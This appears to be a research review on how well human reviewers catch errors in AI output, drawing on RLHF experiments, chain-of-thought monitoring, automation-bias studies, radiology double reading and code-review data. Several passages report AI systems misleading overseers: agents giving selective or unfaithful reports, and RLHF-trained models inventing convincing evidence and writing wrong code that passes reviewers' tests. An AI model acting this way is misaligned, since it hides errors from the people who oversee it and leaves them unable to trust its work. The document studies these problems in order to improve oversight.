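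When a dishonest consultant fooled the judges in Michael's and Khan's experiments, the most common reason was this kind of selective evidence. A reviewer therefore needs the whole log, or help from a second model that has read it and can quote any line that contradicts the report. Yang and colleagues' detector for unfaithful reports suggests that models can search for such lines. The reviewer then only has to compare the agent's claim with the quoted line. For important work, rerunning the tests avoids relying on either model's choice of evidence.

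A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than a log because the model produces it, but it can reveal things that appear nowhere else, such as a decision to skip a failing test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. It also warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it may be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how well current oversight would work as AI systems become more capable, and what could weaken it.

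## How fluent writing and training for approval hide errors

A reviewer who has neither the agent's log nor a second model that has read the log must judge a report by how it reads. Lay readers are most likely to catch surface errors, but models may stop making these errors, and readers may miss them in otherwise well-written text.

### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a text affects how many errors people report in it. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to write some texts persuasively, as if they knew the subject well, and to sound cautious and unsure in others. Online workers who had not seen these instructions were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and mark which kinds of error each text contained.

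The instructions could also change how many errors the models made, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves.

| Tone | Workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident texts had the most factual errors, but workers reported the fewest in them. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught at most about 9% of the faulty confident texts, compared with 57% of the faulty cautious ones. Some of the difference may come from length rather than tone, because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and gave workers fewer claims to check. The sample also had about 60 texts in each of five writing styles, so a few texts could shift the percentages noticeably.

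Workers also overlooked most cases where a text misrepresented the material it was based on, such as the article it summarised. They reported this in 2.6% of the confident texts, while the researchers found it in 19.3%. The workers needed no outside knowledge to catch these errors, since they had the article in front of them. Tone had no significant effect on how often workers reported that a text contradicted itself, but such contradictions were too rare for this result to mean much.

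Another part of the experiment suggests why tone matters. Hosking and colleagues showed workers some texts that answered a different request from the one displayed. The workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request. A poor overall impression apparently led workers to report specific errors that weren't there, and a good impression could similarly make people miss errors.

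Expertise may offer little protection against persuasive writing. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), people screening creative work followed an AI's recommendations on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when the AI gave a written explanation. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. But subjective criteria have no clear right answer, so following the advice did not necessarily make their decisions worse.

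### Contradictions in polished answers

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked at how readers deal with flaws visible in the text. Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Two more academics assessed the same answers and then studied what the evaluators had written.

One question was a request for help planning a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. The chatbot Le Chat recommended three blossom festivals that take place at other times. It mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information, and extra detail tended to raise their opinion of an answer even when the detail was irrelevant.

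In the last round, the evaluators had to report errors, and some questions were about things that do not exist. One question was about what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators objected.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that readers of a fluent answer tend to fill in its gaps and reconcile its conflicting statements as they read. The evaluators also treated length and the number of references as signs of quality. On a question about the rights of delayed bus passengers, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the extra length did not improve the answer proportionately.

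This small study reports no catch rates. Nobody evaluated clumsily written versions of the same answers, so the study can't separate the effect of fluency from the effects of fatigue or answer length.

### Right and wrong answers that look alike

Readers could learn to spot errors if wrong answers were written differently from right ones. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for such differences in answers from a small Apple model that runs on users' devices. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100, and it was no higher when the answers were right than when they were wrong.

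The researchers collected 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They compared the two groups on 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. They also trained two classifiers to predict from these features alone whether an answer was right.

The classifiers' scores measure how often each would pick out the wrong answer when given a right one and a wrong one, both chosen at random. Guessing would score 50%. The simpler classifier scored 54.8% and the more elaborate one 56.6%.

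Pandey and colleagues then used an *equivalence test*. An ordinary statistical test may fail to find a difference because there is too little data. An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference is small. Researchers choose a margin below which a difference would not matter, then check whether the range of plausible values stays within it. Pandey and colleagues set the margin at 60%, the lowest score they thought would make a filter even slightly useful. Both classifiers passed the test because their entire ranges were below 60%.

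"Equivalent" here means that any difference is too small to be useful, not that the answers are identical. The simpler classifier's plausible range was 52.5% to 57.1%, so it probably did slightly better than guessing. The answers would have failed the test with a margin of 55%. But both scores correspond to a *d′* of only about 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the teaching experts in *EduPanel* on the smallest planted errors.

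The 15 features describe the form of an answer, not its content, so a reader who knows the subject or notices that the answer is absurd could still reject it. The audit involved no human readers, so it shows only that style would give them almost no help with this model's short answers. Style may reveal a little more with other models, since the same method scored between 54% and 64% on three other small models.

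Pandey and colleagues found a better signal by asking the model the same question five times and rejecting its answer if the replies disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, their percentages imply that this rule rejected 54 of 59 wrong answers (92%) and 20 of 44 right ones (45%). A lay reader can do something similar by hand, but will miss errors that the model repeats every time, as with Sonnet on the household tasks.

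### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook an error, this process can reward answers that contain it.

Training for approval may also reward a confident tone. In Hosking's experiment, texts that sounded more confident tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, the model with the fullest form of RLHF, sounded more confident than other models with equal quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out mathematical conditions under which people's preferences can push a model towards uncritical agreement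 with its users.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people caught a model's errors before and after the model was trained for human approval. For the reading task, they recruited 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument.

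For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Change in approval | Catch rate before → after | Wrong judgements overall before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% |
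| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, a stand-in for human checks | +14.3 points | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, although the share that was correct barely changed. With general chatbot ratings, that share went from about 52% to about 50%. In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time. These catch rates are generous, because Wen and colleagues counted a reviewer who was exactly 50% confident as having rejected the answer.

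The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and tried slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the change. A few gullible people did not produce the result either, since nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the readers made more mistakes after training.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a surface error that evaluators easily spotted. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after training some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the slips programmers look for first.

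Training had removed many of the surface errors without making the answers more accurate. Reviewers could still have caught many of the remaining errors by carefully comparing the answers with the passage or running a wider set of tests, but that takes more time or skill.

### How typical was the training?

A later re-run by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. They examined the experiment's code and found that, in the reading task, the model that predicted people's ratings never saw the passage, so its predictions could not reflect whether an argument was true. The model in training usually saw only the start of the passage. They estimate that this shortened text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. Training could hardly make the answers more accurate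 under these conditions, but it could still make them more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used general chatbot ratings, but with the full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the predicted ratings rose, although it had done so when they re-ran the original setup. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

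No human reviewers judged the repaired model's outputs, so nobody knows whether its remaining errors were easier to catch. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the other reading version or the programming task. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that task. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only what this experiment shows about it.

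Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts, and they say they withheld the passage from the rating model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models more misleading, but it doesn't undermine the results from human reviewers. With the same time and tools, people caught far fewer errors in the models' outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were about as accurate as before. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of a stand-in for human approval, and when those models were wrong, they misled people much less often.

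Together, the two sets of results suggest that training is most likely to hide errors when the rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones, which is often true of weaker reviewers. But the evidence comes from small models, and current ones might behave differently.

### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

A reviewer who cannot judge an answer can still say so and pass the answer to someone who can. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI offers an answer.

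The researchers asked all participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. Some participants had access to advice from an AI model. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to save effort.

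In the first four experiments, participants saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, but in the fifth it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Answered correctly, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
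| First | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| Second | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| Third, no payment | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The advice must have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the fourth experiment, without payment, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 87% with the advice, while "I don't know" responses fell by 30 percentage points and correct answers by 17. In the third experiment, which also measured confidence, people without payment rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

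Payment made people more careful. In the fourth experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with payment, compared with 5.3 without it. Among people with access to AI, payment also raised accuracy each time it was tested. But even with payment, people with AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Based on the table, people with both AI and payment in the fourth experiment lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about half a cent and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

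Si's fact-checkers were also less accurate with a wrong AI explanation than with no help. But neither result means that AI advice usually makes people less accurate. When a model is mostly right, people can do well by answering what they know and deferring to it on the rest. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct. Their task was film trivia, and people whose job is to review an AI's work might be more suspicious.

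### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

None of Marcoccia's participants received advice from a person, so the experiments can't show whether people defer to AI in particular or to any confident answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) distinguished these possibilities in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by changing only the name of the source.

Researchers showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, each already labelled right or wrong, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The rest saw one with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI system,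 and each teacher then gave a mark.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were further from the fair mark if they thought it came from an AI (1.59 points on average) than if they thought it came from a colleague (1.39 points). In the researchers' statistical model, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with 0.20 points between the averages. When the suggestion was too lenient, where teachers thought it came from made no statistically significant difference.

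If most marks lay between 5 and 8, teachers corrected a little over half of the harsh error when they believed a colleague had made it and a little under half when they believed the AI had, so the AI label accounts for only a small part of the problem. Teachers left much of the error in place in both cases, although they could have found it by counting to four. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the uncorrected error may reflect ordinary disagreement about marking.

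Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to how teachers saw the AI's ability and responsibility. This explanation is less secure than the main result because the teachers gave these opinions after choosing their marks, and on average they rated the AI less favourably than the colleague. Deference to the AI was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology.

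## Radiology double reading

Long before AI, hospitals were studying how well professionals check each other's work. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes how researchers in the late 1940s compared four types of chest X-ray used in mass screening for tuberculosis. The results varied more between readers than between types of image, so the researchers recommended that at least two people read every film independently.

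Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, call this *double reading*. The second reader may or may not see the first reader's report. If the two disagree, the hospital can act on either reader's suspicion, ask them to reach a consensus, or bring in a third reader. In one study, double reading a third of all examinations took an estimated 20–25% of working hours at the institutions involved.

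### Disagreements and errors

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies, excluding any that dealt only with screening, breast X-rays or trainees' reports. The rate of significant discrepancies between readers ranged from 0.4% to 22%.

Both extremes come from studies in which the second reader was a sub-specialist, a radiologist who concentrates on one part of the body or one group of patients. The lowest rate was for routine emergency head scans and the highest was for children referred to a specialist hospital, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of case. But sub-specialists generally changed more reports than second readers whose training was similar to the first reader's. Neuroradiologists who re-read scans reported by other neuroradiologists at the same institution found significant discrepancies in 2%, while neuroradiologists who re-read scans reported by general radiologists at another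 hospital found major discrepancies in 13%.

In *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) distinguish a discrepancy, which is a disagreement between two readers, from an error, which is a reading that conflicts with a suitable standard, such as a biopsy. They add that two readers who agree may both be wrong.

*Performance of Double Reading Mammography in an Iranian Population* (Moradi, Ganji and colleagues, 2013) shows that disagreements between two readers can far outnumber the cancers that one of them missed. Two experienced radiologists independently read mammograms (breast X-rays) of 642 breasts. In 132 cases, one reader's assessment was positive, usually a request for more tests, and the other's was negative. After biopsies or two years of follow-up, only one of the 132 turned out to be cancer.

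Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier reports. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes an experiment in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own.

Many of the studies with sub-specialists as second readers treated the sub-specialist's opinion as correct, which could inflate the number of apparent errors. Two of these studies had a final diagnosis for some of the disagreements, and the sub-specialist's reading was more accurate in 84% and 90% of those cases.

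Even a real discrepancy may make little difference to the patient. In a study of 512 abdominal scans of injured people, a second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but only 2.3% of patients received different care as a result.

### Missed findings and misjudged findings

Radiologists divide their errors into two types. In a *perceptual* error, the reader does not notice an abnormality visible in the image. In an *interpretive* (or cognitive) error, the reader notices it but misjudges what it means. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total.

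The share of errors that are perceptual varies between settings. Geijer and Geijer list two studies of scans from outside hospitals. Perceptual errors made up 64% of errors in one and 26% in the other, which covered injured patients.

In a classification of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre, 42% were cases where the radiologist had not reported something visible. In another 22%, the radiologist had found one abnormality and stopped looking for more, a habit known as *satisfaction of search*. Only 9% came from attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Another 6% came from relying uncritically on an earlier report, so radiologists were already deferring too much when the earlier opinion came from a person.

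Missing most of these abnormalities is an expertise error for a layperson, but missing many of them is closer to a surface error for a radiologist, who would recognise them once someone pointed them out. A second reader with the same training can help with perceptual errors just by looking again, but interpretive errors are more likely to need a reader who knows more.

### Errors that are obvious afterwards

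Brady also cites a 1993 study of women whose breast cancer had shown up on a mammogram before anyone could feel it. Reviewers checked the women's earlier mammograms for signs of the cancer. Blind reviews identified signs in 41% of cases, compared with 75% when reviewers knew about the later cancer.

The earlier images were the same in both conditions, so the extra 34 percentage points probably came from knowing there was something to find. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe one would have predicted an outcome one already knows. The 41% is a better guide to what a second reader might have caught at the time, but Brady gives no matching false-alarm rate for healthy women.

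The same caution applies to AI errors that investigators trace after something has gone wrong. An engineer who knows that a program leaked customer data may find the faulty line in minutes, but this does not show that a reviewer with no reason to suspect a leak should have noticed it.

### How much a second reader adds

Suppose a reader catches 30% of errors. If every error is equally hard and two readers work separately, together they catch

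1 − 0.7² = 51%.

Now suppose that each reader has a 60% chance of catching any given error in one half of the errors, and that nobody catches the other half. One reader still catches 30% overall. Two readers catch 84% of the first half and none of the second, or 42% overall. A third reader raises this to 47%, and no number of readers can catch more than 50%. If every error were equally hard to catch, three readers would catch 66% and ten would catch 97%.

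The readers do not influence each other in either case. They miss the same errors because those errors are hard for everyone. More generally, if *c* is the chance that a reader catches a particular error and *C* is the average of *c* over all errors, two readers with the same abilities catch

1 − (1 − *C*)² − Var(*c*),

where Var(*c*), the variance of *c*, measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. In the example, *c* is 0.6 for half of the errors and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.09. This accounts for the drop from 51% to 42%.

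Several studies in Geijer and Geijer's review measured how much of the disease one reader found and how much two readers found. The table compares these results with what two readers would find if their misses were unrelated.

| What they read | One reader found | Two readers found | Two readers, if misses were unrelated | Share of the first reader's misses that the second found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
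| Chest X-rays, for lung cancer | 33% | 46% | 55% | 19% |
| Chest CT scans, for small nodules (2005, US) | 50% | 63% | 75% | 26% |
| Chest CT scans, for small nodules (2005, Germany) | 64% | 79% | 87% | 42% |
| Barium X-rays of the bowel | 68% | 82% | 90% | 44% |
| Breast MRI scans | 80% | 91% | 96% | 55% |

Two readers together always found less than they would have if their misses had been unrelated. In the lung cancer study, a reader who found 33% of all cancers found only about 19% of those a colleague had missed. A reviewer's catch rate on a whole set of errors therefore overstates the share of remaining errors they will catch after someone else has checked the work.

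Second readers also add false alarms. Adding a second reader raised the share of healthy cases flagged from 8% to 13% for the chest X-rays, from 4% to 9% for the barium X-rays and from 12% to 19% for breast MRI.

A second reader can add little when the first is already good. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) analysed mammograms from 6.1 million women in the English breast screening programme, where two people read every case. First readers found about 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women. Second readers found roughly another 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 that the first had missed, an increase of about 6% to 13%.

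These figures leave out cancers that both readers missed. Screening in Germany detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the rest may have been impossible to see at the time.

In the lung cancer study, having the two readers reach a consensus removed the extra false alarms from double reading, but also most of the extra cancers it found. Pairs who read the X-rays together and agreed on a verdict found 37% of cancers, compared with 46% when either reader's suspicion was enough to flag an X-ray. The consensus pairs had a false-alarm rate of 8%, the same as a single reader.

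In another study of chest X-rays, the most effective method was to have a third reader settle each dispute without knowing what the first two had disagreed about. This reduced errors by 37%. Managers of AI review could likewise ask a third person for a fresh judgement without showing them the argument.

### Radiographers as second readers

Most second readers in these studies were at least as qualified as the first. English breast screening also uses *radiographers*, who are trained to take X-rays but are not doctors. Those who read mammograms have completed a university-accredited course in interpreting them.

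*Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers in the English programme. Together they read 1.4 million mammograms in a year. To "recall" a woman means to ask her back for more tests.

| First reader | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | Recalled | Share of recalls that were cancer |
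|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 7.84 | 5.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiographers | 7.53 | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| More than 10 years' experience | 7.75 | 4.8% | 17.5% |
| 5 years' experience or less | 7.71 | 5.8% | 14.9% |

None of the differences between radiologists and radiographers was statistically significant. Readers with more than ten years' experience found no more cancers than newer readers, but recalled fewer women without cancer.

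*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* also found that radiographers and radiologists detected cancer at similar rates, but it is not fully independent evidence because the three years it covers include the same year. Consultant radiographers, the more senior group, recalled slightly more women than radiologists did. Practice had the same effect as experience. Readers with 15,000 cases a year recalled 3.8% of women and those with 2,000 recalled 5.8%, but both groups found cancer about equally often.

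An earlier study, *Can Radiographers Read Screening Mammograms?*, tested two radiographers on 1,000 mammograms that a consultant radiologist had already read. The radiographers recalled every woman whose cancer the radiologist had found, and 32 of 90 women whose cancers were found only later, between screening rounds. This does not prove that they saw more than the radiologist, because recalling women more readily would also catch more of these cancers. When three radiographers later acted as second readers for 54,000 mammograms, they found cancers and recalled women at rates similar to the radiologists'.

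Radiographers therefore match radiologists at finding cancer on screening mammograms. The studies do not break this result down by type of abnormality, so radiographers could still be weaker on particular signs of cancer. Radiographers also make the same narrow decision, whether to recall the woman, thousands of times a year. The result is encouraging for AI oversight in jobs that are just as narrow and repetitive, but it is little evidence of how well an office manager would review a contract one day and a computer program the next.

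### Trainees and errors in written reports

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested trainees and specialists on a task closer to reviewing AI output. Twelve radiologists in China checked 100 written reports for errors without seeing the images. Four were residents (still in training), four were attendings (qualified specialists), and four were senior radiologists. Fifty of the reports contained a total of 64 planted errors.

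Many of the errors were contradictions that a layperson could notice. In one type of error, the report placed a bone fragment in the left hand in one section and the right hand in another. An "omission" meant missing words. For example, a report might describe a thickened sinus lining but leave it out of the conclusion and call the scan normal.

| Type of error | Seniors caught | Attendings caught | Residents caught |
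|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted words | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Wrong words inserted | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Spelling | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Wrong side of the body | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Other, such as wrong dates or units | 77% | 65% | 23% |

On average, the twelve radiologists caught 61.8% of the omissions. Each person had only 12 to find, so differences between individuals are uncertain. The omissions were also relatively easy to catch, because other words in the report often revealed that something was missing.

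Residents caught 45% of all errors and seniors caught 81%. Each person raised false alarms in only 2% to 8% of the reports, so the residents went wrong mainly by missing errors.

Experience helped a surprising amount with contradictions and spelling. Senior radiologists may read reports more carefully, or know which details to compare. If so, even surface errors in a specialist document are easier to catch for people used to reading such documents. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a smaller gap in an earlier experiment with similar errors, in which seniors caught 89.3% and a combined group of attendings and residents caught 80.0%.

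Shen and colleagues also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1, which caught 84% of the planted errors after seeing six example reports. They then ran it on 800 real reports, where errors were less common. It flagged 207 reports, of which 117 contained errors. A reviewer who relied on the model would have had to dismiss the other 90 flags, about 43%, as false alarms.

### Wrong suggestions from an AI

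In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram using BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were all correct in the first 10 cases, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
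|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers corrected it more than twice as often as inexperienced readers, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

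A reader who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70% on the last 40 cases. If the percentages in the table apply to those cases, only the very experienced readers did better, scoring about 71%. The moderately experienced readers scored about 64% and the inexperienced about 62%.

The experiment had no condition without suggestions, a limitation its researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the twelve mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway, so the wrong suggestions may not explain the whole drop. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also notes that the error rate was far higher than in real systems and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

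In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with marks from a real AI system. On 14 cancers that the system had failed to mark, their median catch rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images when using the AI.

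The missing marks may not explain all of this fall, because the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. They also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, 61% compared with 79% when they read alone. The study had few readers, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

### AI in a real screening programme

MASAI, a Swedish trial run under normal working conditions, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard double reading of their mammograms or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked any suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones.

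*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the woman's last scheduled screening.

| Result | Double reading | Reading with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
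| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial that Sánchez summarises, which also found that AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its only aim, which was to show that the rate was not much worse with AI. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

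MASAI does not contradict the experiments that gave people wrong suggestions. As in the sandwiching experiments, people and software can do better together even if the people rarely correct the software's mistakes. When the software in MASAI gave a mammogram with cancer a low risk score, only one radiologist read it, probably without a software mark on the cancer.

In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, so the AI's misses could not influence their readings. The AI and a radiologist could still miss the same hard cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that an AI and one radiologist found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

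### How far radiology resembles AI oversight

Some of these findings should apply outside radiology, because reviewers in any field can miss the same hard errors as each other or follow a wrong suggestion they have already seen. A second reviewer will therefore probably catch fewer errors than the simple calculation predicts, unless the two reviewers have different skills or see different evidence.

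Double reading in radiology also has advantages that review of AI work often lacks. The second reader usually knows as much as the first and does the whole task again, instead of judging a finished answer. Both readers have the same amount of material to examine, whereas a coding agent can write more in an hour than a person can carefully read in a day. Biopsies and later scans often show which reader was right, so hospitals can measure their readers' accuracy and correct them. The first radiologist also hasn't been trained to write reports that win the second one's approval.

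Double reading differs from reviewing an agent's summary mainly in that both readers see the same image. It therefore tests how well people catch errors of attention and expertise, but provides almost no evidence about hidden-information errors, where reviewers can't see what they would need to find the mistake. The radiologists in Shen's study had only the report's text, so their position was closer to that of someone reading an agent's summary. They could notice when a report had "left" in one place and "right" in another. If a report had used "left" throughout for a fracture on the right, even the most senior radiologist would have needed to open the image to catch the error.

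## Records of review at work: code, court filings and clinical notes

A hospital can often learn from a biopsy which of two readers was right, but most workplaces never get such an answer. They know what their reviewers objected to and what went wrong later. An error that everyone missed is recorded only if it causes trouble and somebody traces that back to the error.

This blind spot makes reviewers look better than they are. Suppose a company's programs contain 100 errors. Reviewers catch 30, another 10 cause failures that someone traces to the code, and 60 never come to light. The company knows of 40 errors, 30 of which its reviewers caught, so their catch rate appears to be 75% when it is really 30%. If *C* is the true catch rate and *s* is the share of missed errors that surface later, the apparent catch rate is

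*C* ÷ (*C* + (1 − *C*) × *s*).

As *s* approaches zero, the apparent catch rate approaches 100%, however few errors the reviewers catch. The record is therefore most misleading for errors that cause no visible trouble. A program that crashes gets attention within hours, but a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

### What reviewers of human-written code find

Researchers classified code review findings long before AI wrote much code. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) studied nine reviews at an engineering software company and 23 by university students. They separated *functional* defects, which can make a program fail, from defects that only make the code harder to understand or change, such as a misleading name or a duplicated passage.

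Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, applied nearly the same categories to the changes that programmers made to their code during review. The results were similar, leaving out complaints that turned out to be mistaken:

| Setting | What the researchers classified | Maintainability | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Defects that reviewers reported | 77% | 23% |
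| University course | Defects that reviewers reported | 85% | 15% |
| Two open-source projects | More than 1,400 changes made during review | About 75% | About 25% |

In a survey of 873 developers and testers at Microsoft, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when researchers sorted 570 of the company's review comments, only 14% concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors. Five comments concerned security. Developers said that finding defects required a better understanding of the change than any other goal of review, and some admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code.

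None of these percentages measures the share of defects that reviewers caught. If a review finds 75 maintainability problems and 25 functional ones, the code may have had only those 25 functional defects, or it may have had 250, of which the reviewers caught one in ten. The programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had also tested their code before the review, which may have left fewer functional defects to find.

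The company's reviewers found more design problems, such as a function in the wrong part of the program, while the students found more minor ones, such as unused variables. This fits the idea that experience helps with less obvious errors, but the company's programs were also far larger and had more design to criticise.

The records also contain a little evidence about false alarms. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an earlier study of 130 code inspections in which 22% of the findings were mistaken. The researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate because they did not know how much of the code was correct.

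To find code reviews to study, Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 established open-source projects that claimed to review their code continuously, and only two reviewed every change.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

From January 2024 to April 2026, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company where review was routine before AI arrived. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the share labelled as AI-written rose to about 90%. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

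Human review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the company's total output roughly tripled. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and if the 32% share applies to them, about 99 had no human review.

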